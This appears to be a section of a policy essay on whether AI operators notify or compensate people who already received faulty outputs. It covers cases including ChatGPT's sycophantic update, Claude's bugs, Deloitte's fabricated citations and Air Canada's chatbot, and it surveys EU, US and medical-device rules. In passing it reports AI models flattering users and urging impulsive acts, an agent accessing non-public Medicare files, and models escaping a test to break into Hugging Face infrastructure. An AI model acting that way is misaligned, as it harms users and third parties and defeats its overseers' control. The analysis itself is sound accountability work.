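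To estimate that share, researchers would need to know how many people received each output, how severe the possible harm was, how much of it the operator could still prevent, and what acting would have required. None of the three studies measured these things. For some individual cases, a company or tribunal has published an account that includes some of this information.

### ChatGPT's flattering answers

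In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

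OpenAI quickly fixed the model for future conversations. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

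OpenAI offered a public explanation to people who had already received the bad answers, but it listed no plan to contact them, mark the affected conversations or suggest that they reconsider the chatbot's advice. It gave no reason for leaving the answers alone.

There is a reasonable defence for not warning users. Most of the flattery was probably harmless, and OpenAI could not easily tell who had acted on a bad answer. Warning every user would have worried many people unnecessarily.

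But OpenAI could have placed a short note on saved conversations from those few days. Suppose reading it cost each person the equivalent of 10p in time and worry, and it helped one reader in 100,000 avoid a serious loss. The note would be worthwhile if that loss exceeded £10,000. Someone about to leave a job or stop a medical treatment could easily have that much at stake, and OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The one in 100,000 is a guess, and the note wouldn't be worthwhile if the true figure were much lower, but the decision was close enough that the question needed an answer.

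These recipients were also unlikely to discover the problem on their own. OpenAI had released the update partly because users who tried it seemed to like it. A wrong train time becomes obvious at the station, but someone whose bad idea a chatbot has praised may remember the answer as helpful.

### The bugs in Claude

Anthropic's problem in the summer of 2025 was harder to spot. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

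Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic's incident log entry *Model output quality* (2025) states that staff had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by September 12. On September 17, Anthropic closed the incident and published its technical report, in which it promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating complaints.

A bug can affect a small share of requests but a much larger share of users. Anthropic's status notice, as Willison reported in *Anthropic status* (2025), said that the longest-running bug, which misrouted requests, had affected "a small percentage" of those sent to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The technical report put the share at 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of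 server.

These figures are compatible because programmers send many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the errors clustered, since a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An operator deciding whom to tell should therefore count people as well as outputs, because a fault in a small percentage of requests can affect a much larger percentage of people.

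Anthropic's public notices were more useful than a general apology because they gave the dates and the models, so a programmer who had relied on Claude in the last days of August could go back and check the code. The company did not announce individual notices to affected users or explain why it was not sending any.

Users don't need to be notified about stray Thai characters, since they can see them. But a notice about a subtle mistake in a program could still prevent much of the harm months later, because the program may stay in use for years. Anthropic explained that the bugs were harder to diagnose because its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Privacy is a good reason for not searching conversations for wrong answers, but a weaker reason for not sending notices. The company had counted the people whose messages went to the wrong servers, so it might have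 been able to identify them without reading anything they wrote.

### Deloitte's corrected report

Deloitte Australia, a consulting firm, did more for its client, though the immediate harm was probably smaller. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. In August, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out that the report cited research that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

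The department posted a corrected version in early October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Unlike the first version, the new one disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte issued a corrected output and gave its client a partial refund. Both were easy compared with what OpenAI faced, because Deloitte had one client, a contract with a price, and a list of references that anyone could check. The errors were embarrassing and newspapers had already reported them, so Deloitte would have found it hard to leave them uncorrected.

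The correction was less complete for other readers. Someone who had downloaded the July version and repeated the invented quotation would learn of the mistake only from the news or by returning to the department's website. Jobseekers had the most at stake, and they mainly needed to know whether the errors had affected the recommendations. For that, they had only the assurances of the organisations that had written and commissioned the report.

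### Air Canada's refusal

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. He applied after his trip, but the airline refused because it did not give the discount after travel.

By February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to honour the answer the chatbot had already given. Instead, it offered the customer a C$200 coupon for a future flight, which he turned down.

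Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. It also denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

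Reports differ on what Air Canada did with its chatbot. Pi and colleagues write that the company updated it after the ruling, while Popchanovska and colleagues write that the company suspended it.

This was the easiest of the cases to remediate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the airline knew his name and what he had paid, and a refund would have repaired most of the loss. Air Canada may have feared that paying him would encourage similar claims, but any other customers who had relied on the same answer had lost money too. The tribunal was deciding only Moffatt's claim and did not order the airline to look for other affected customers, so its decision did not directly help anyone else the chatbot had misled.

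### The Medicare files

An agent can also harm an organisation that wasn't using it. In September 2026, OpenAI notified the Australian government that in June one of the company's agents had accessed non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI could not undo the agent's access or fix it with a corrected answer, but a notice would still allow the government to close the route the agent had used, look for copies of the files and decide whether anyone else needed to know. Those steps become less effective with time, and the notice came two to four months after the access. How much of that delay OpenAI is responsible for depends on when it discovered the access.

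If files like these contained patients' details, an operator that told only the government would be relying on it to tell the patients. That may be the right choice, since the government knows who the patients are and how to reach them, but the operator should still confirm that somebody is notifying them.

### Who received a remedy

In the other four cases, people received a model's words, which makes the responses easier to compare.

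| Case | What people received | When the operator knew | Forward fix | For past recipients | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flattering and sometimes harmful advice, April 2025 | By April 27 | New instructions that night, then the old version | Public explanation | None for leaving the answers alone |
| Anthropic | Worse answers, August to September 2025 | Complaints from early August, causes by September 12 | Repairs to each bug and better tests | Public explanation with dates and models | None for not contacting users |
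| Deloitte | Report with invented references, July 2025 | After Rudge's criticism in August | Little said in public | Corrected report and partial refund | Recommendations unaffected, according to the department |
| Air Canada | Wrong advice on a fare, November 2022 | By February 2023 | Promised an update | Coupon offered, then damages under the tribunal's order | Correct policy was on the website, and the airline denied responsibility |

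Money went to people who could put a dollar amount on their loss and had someone pressing their case. Deloitte's client had a contract, and Moffatt had bought a ticket and took his claim to a tribunal. Users of ChatGPT and Claude received public explanations instead. Severity doesn't explain the difference, since urging a distressed person to act on impulse could do far more damage than inventing a footnote.

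This difference would make sense if operators tend to find their own errors minor when nobody can make them pay, but it also has a more innocent explanation. Refunding one client is simple. OpenAI would have had to reach a very large number of people, most of whom had lost nothing, and it could not have calculated what the others had lost. An honest operator that weighed harm against cost might also have refunded Deloitte's client and sent no individual notices to ChatGPT's users.

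The two explanations are hard to tell apart because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published its reasoning about past recipients. Both wrote long, fairly candid accounts of what had gone wrong internally. Outsiders could have judged the decision if the companies had also estimated how many people might have relied on the bad answers and explained why a notice was or was not worthwhile.

These five cases can't show how common each kind of response is. All of them became public, involved large organisations, and were documented well enough to compare. An insurer that quietly corrected 3,000 wrong quotes would be missing from this group, as would one that found the same error and hid it. The companies also wrote much of the record, and only the Air Canada case produced findings from an independent tribunal.

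A random sample of a hundred incidents from an operator's own log would be better evidence of whether operators remediate when they should than another thousand newspaper stories. For each incident, an outside auditor would record when staff learned of the fault, how many people had received the output, how many of them the operator told, and how long it took to tell them.

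## What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves how much to do for people who had received bad answers. In some fields, operators have less choice because legislators or regulators have set the threshold for remediation. The American rule on correcting laboratory reports, for example, leaves very little choice. Most newer AI rules deal with the system, and few help people who already have its outputs.

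### Fixing high-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers, sort job applicants or form part of a medical device. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, such as a bank, which uses it. Either could discover a bad output.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The amended wording is on the European Commission's *Article 20* page.

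All of these remedies act on the system, not the outputs it has already produced. Even a recall only takes the system out of use. Suppose a credit model has given 900 applicants the wrong score. Its provider could comply with Article 20 by disabling the model and telling the bank. The article would not require the bank to reconsider the applicants, though the notice would give it a good reason to.

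A system can meet the Act's standards and still make mistakes, since the Act doesn't require perfect accuracy. Article 20 would not apply to those mistakes.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 is closer to the problem of delivered outputs because it starts from harm. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authorities about any "serious incident". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises the definition as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly results in one of these outcomes:

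- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

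| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so a provider that wants to fix the system quickly should keep a copy of the faulty version. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

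The rule covers many delivered outputs because it includes harm caused "indirectly." Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Latham & Watkins explain, a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis even if the harm came only after a doctor acted on it. The provider would also have to report a loan refusal that followed a flawed AI assessment.

Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities, but not to tell the patient or the borrower. It also applies only once the incident has led to harm. A provider that discovers 300 wrong dosing intervals before anyone has fallen ill may have nothing to report, although a correction would prevent the most harm at that point.

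### When the EU rules start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. Article 20 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it applies from August 2, 2028.

The start date for Article 73 is less clear, because the amending regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains it. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2, 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The bank's reading fits the amended text better, because the rules defining high-risk systems start only on those dates. The Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A provider selling a hiring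 tool in 2026 would therefore have no reporting duty yet under Article 73.

That exemption could last for years, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider that finds a serious fault in an older system might need to redesign the system to fix it. Awkwardly, a significant redesign would make the whole Act apply to that system, although writing to past recipients would not.

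The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, 2025, and invited comments until November 7, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amending regulation was published in July 2026, reported that the final version was still not out, and it seems not to have been published since. Operators should treat the examples of the doctor and the borrower as the Commission's provisional view.

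### False statements about a named person

EU data protection law requires more action on past outputs if they are about an identifiable person. Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Under Article 19, the organisation must then tell each recipient it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients were if they ask.

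Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the chatbot invents a conviction for fraud. If the applicant complains, correcting the model would protect her when the next recruiter asks. Article 19 would also require the operator to tell the first recruiter about the correction. The duty exists for the applicant's benefit, so it applies even though the recruiter never asked for one.

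How much work this takes would depend on the operator's records. If a search of saved conversations for the applicant's unusual name found 12 accounts, the operator could hardly call sending 12 messages a disproportionate effort. If her name were common, staff might have to read thousands of conversations about other people, which would intrude on users' privacy. If the operator had already deleted the conversations, notification would be impossible. "Disproportionate effort" therefore works somewhat like the cost rule, except that the operator has a duty to tell people unless it can justify an exception.

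Nobody has yet settled how these articles apply to chatbots. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about ChatGPT's answer to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked what it knew about him. The answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children and tried to kill the third. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* reported that the answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

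Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. Those measures would not identify other people who might have read the same story. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the internet and it no longer called Holmen a murderer, but Noyb maintained that the false information remained in the system.

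The complaint has since moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. He adds that a made-up answer may count as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. The story about Holmen seems to pass that test because it used his full name and real details.

OpenAI's reply to an earlier complaint suggests why rectification is difficult. In 2024 noyb objected that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for its founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's comments in TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that this was impossible. It could only block the date from appearing in response to certain prompts. Blocking might be an adequate fix for future answers, but people who had already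 seen the wrong date would still have it. Even if an operator can't change what its model has learned, it may still be able to write to them.

In 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws while developing ChatGPT, and that Canadians faced obstacles in correcting information about themselves. The privacy commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reported that OpenAI agreed, among other things, to explain better how users can challenge ChatGPT's accuracy. That helps people who know about a false statement, but most people would never learn what a chatbot had told somebody else about them.

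### The American duty to warn after a sale

American product law comes closest to a general rule about when a seller should contact past customers. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law in "Restatements", which state courts can adopt or ignore. Section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a seller liable for harm that results from failing to warn customers after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned them. A reasonable seller would do so when all four of these conditions hold:

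1. There is a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property, and the seller knows this or reasonably should know it.
2. The seller can identify those who might need a warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

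These conditions contain most of the cost rule. The comparison of risk and burden states the rule in words, and whether people can act on a warning roughly measures how much harm is still avoidable. The "reasonably should know" standard improves on leaving the estimates to the operator, because a seller can't escape the duty by declining to investigate.

The main difference is that section 10 imposes a duty only if every condition is met, whereas under the cost rule a high value for one term can offset a low value for another. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous advice to 5,000 anonymous users, and the expected harm is £2 million. A public notice would cost £50,000 and prevent a tenth of the harm, or £200,000. The cost rule clearly favours the notice. Under section 10, the operator could argue that it had no duty because it could not identify the users, and the outcome would depend on how strictly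 the court read "identify".

Section 10 also doesn't cover losses that are only financial. If a tax chatbot's mistake would cost 10,000 customers £40 each, and an email could prevent those losses for almost nothing, the cost rule would favour sending it. But section 10 would not require the email, because the customers would suffer no injury or property damage.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas or expressions within it. Under that distinction, a claim over a wrong answer looks like one about design if the operator's filter failed, but like one about expression if the complaint is only that the words were false.

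### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

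Under the directive, a manufacturer can remain responsible for a product after selling it. If a defect arose from a later update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply a safety update, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it first went on sale. This gives AI companies a strong reason to fix their systems to prevent further bad outputs. The directive doesn't impose a general duty to notify people who received bad outputs before the fix, though a company that warns them in time may have fewer injuries to pay for.

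The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a missed tax refund. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to content such as the text of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether bad medical advice from a chatbot is more like a fault in software or a mistake in a book.

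### Corrections and recalls of medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days of starting. Under the regulations, a correction can be a repair, a change of label or an inspection of the device where it is, and inspection includes monitoring patients. A correction can therefore extend to people the device has already affected.

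The FDA sorts recalls, which include many corrections, into three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause harm.

The thresholds combine severity with probability, as the cost rule does, but leave out the cost of acting. A manufacturer doesn't have to report a correction if the risk is too low for the first two classes, but it must keep a record of what it did and why it didn't report. A similar record would distinguish a considered decision to do nothing from neglect. The FDA also expects manufacturers to check that recall notices work. Depending on the danger, a manufacturer might follow up with every hospital it notified, with one in ten, or with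 none.

These rules already apply to AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That is partly reassuring, since an early recall often catches a fault before the device has produced many bad outputs. The 43% may overstate how quickly faults emerge, because a device authorised a year before the study could not yet have had a late recall.

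The study counted recalls but not the patients who received a corrected result. If software that reads chest scans has been missing small tumours, a manufacturer could update it in every hospital without anyone re-reading last year's scans, and the recall would still appear in the data. To know whether recalls helped past patients, researchers would need to find out how often manufacturers asked hospitals in a recall notice to re-read old scans, and how many hospitals did.

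### Whether liability discourages corrections

An operator's lawyers may advise it to fix the model quietly. Suppose a bad output is going to injure 30 people, each with a claim worth £10,000. If the operator says nothing, only six work out the cause and claim, which costs the operator £60,000. A notice would prevent 18 of the injuries, but the remaining 12 people would all know whom to sue, and their claims would come to £120,000. Silence saves the operator £60,000, even though the notice would prevent £180,000 of harm.

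American evidence law tries to reduce the risk that a company will leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The court can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company disputes it.

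Rule 407 protects a forward fix better than it protects a notice to past recipients. If an operator repairs its model and writes to users in April, the rule bars someone injured in March from using either step to prove negligence, but not someone injured in May, because the operator acted before that injury. Courts have also often admitted companies' reports on what went wrong, since a report is an analysis and not a safety measure. A letter admitting that "our answer was wrong because we skipped a test" could therefore be riskier than one that only tells people what to do. Rule 407 also doesn't stop the letter from alerting recipients that they have a claim, which may be what the operator fears most.

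State rules differ, and California's courts do not apply theirs to product claims that require no proof of negligence. Under the new EU directive, courts can consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

Legal liability can also push an operator towards correcting. In the example, silence would cost more than correcting if courts made an operator that knew of the danger and kept quiet pay more than double damages. Section 10 lets injured people sue over the silence itself, and American courts can add punitive damages in bad cases. Evidence from outside AI is mixed. Lawsuits multiplied after Bayer recalled Baycol but fell after Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors. No comparable figures exist for AI companies, so it is too early to blame their silence on the law.

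### Ordinary chatbot answers

Suppose a general chatbot tells 3,000 people that they have 12 months to claim a state benefit, when they have only six. Its operator discovers the error while most of them could still claim. None of the rules above would clearly require the operator to tell them.

| Rule | Why it would probably not require a correction |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 73 | A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
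| GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 | The answer is about a deadline, not an identifiable person |
| Restatement, section 10 | The loss is only financial |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The loss is only financial, and the directive provides compensation, not notices |
| American device rules | The chatbot is not a medical device |

Chatbots generally fall in the AI Act's "limited risk" tier, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Their operators must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but have no matching duty to tell them later that the AI was wrong.

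Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which some chatbots run on, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. It is also unclear which incidents the duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. A missed benefit deadline is much further from what the duty was written for, and a report to the AI Office would not reach the 3,000 people.

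Someone who loses money can still sue. *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, reports that a 60-year-old Danish man is suing OpenAI after he followed ChatGPT's advice to stop paying his rent and became homeless. These are allegations, and a court may find that he misread the advice or that OpenAI owed him nothing. But a claimant who wins, as Air Canada's customer did, usually gets compensation only for himself. A claimant also has to know that the answer was wrong before he can sue. Most of the 3,000 people would find out when the benefits office turned them down, unless the operator chose to tell them first.
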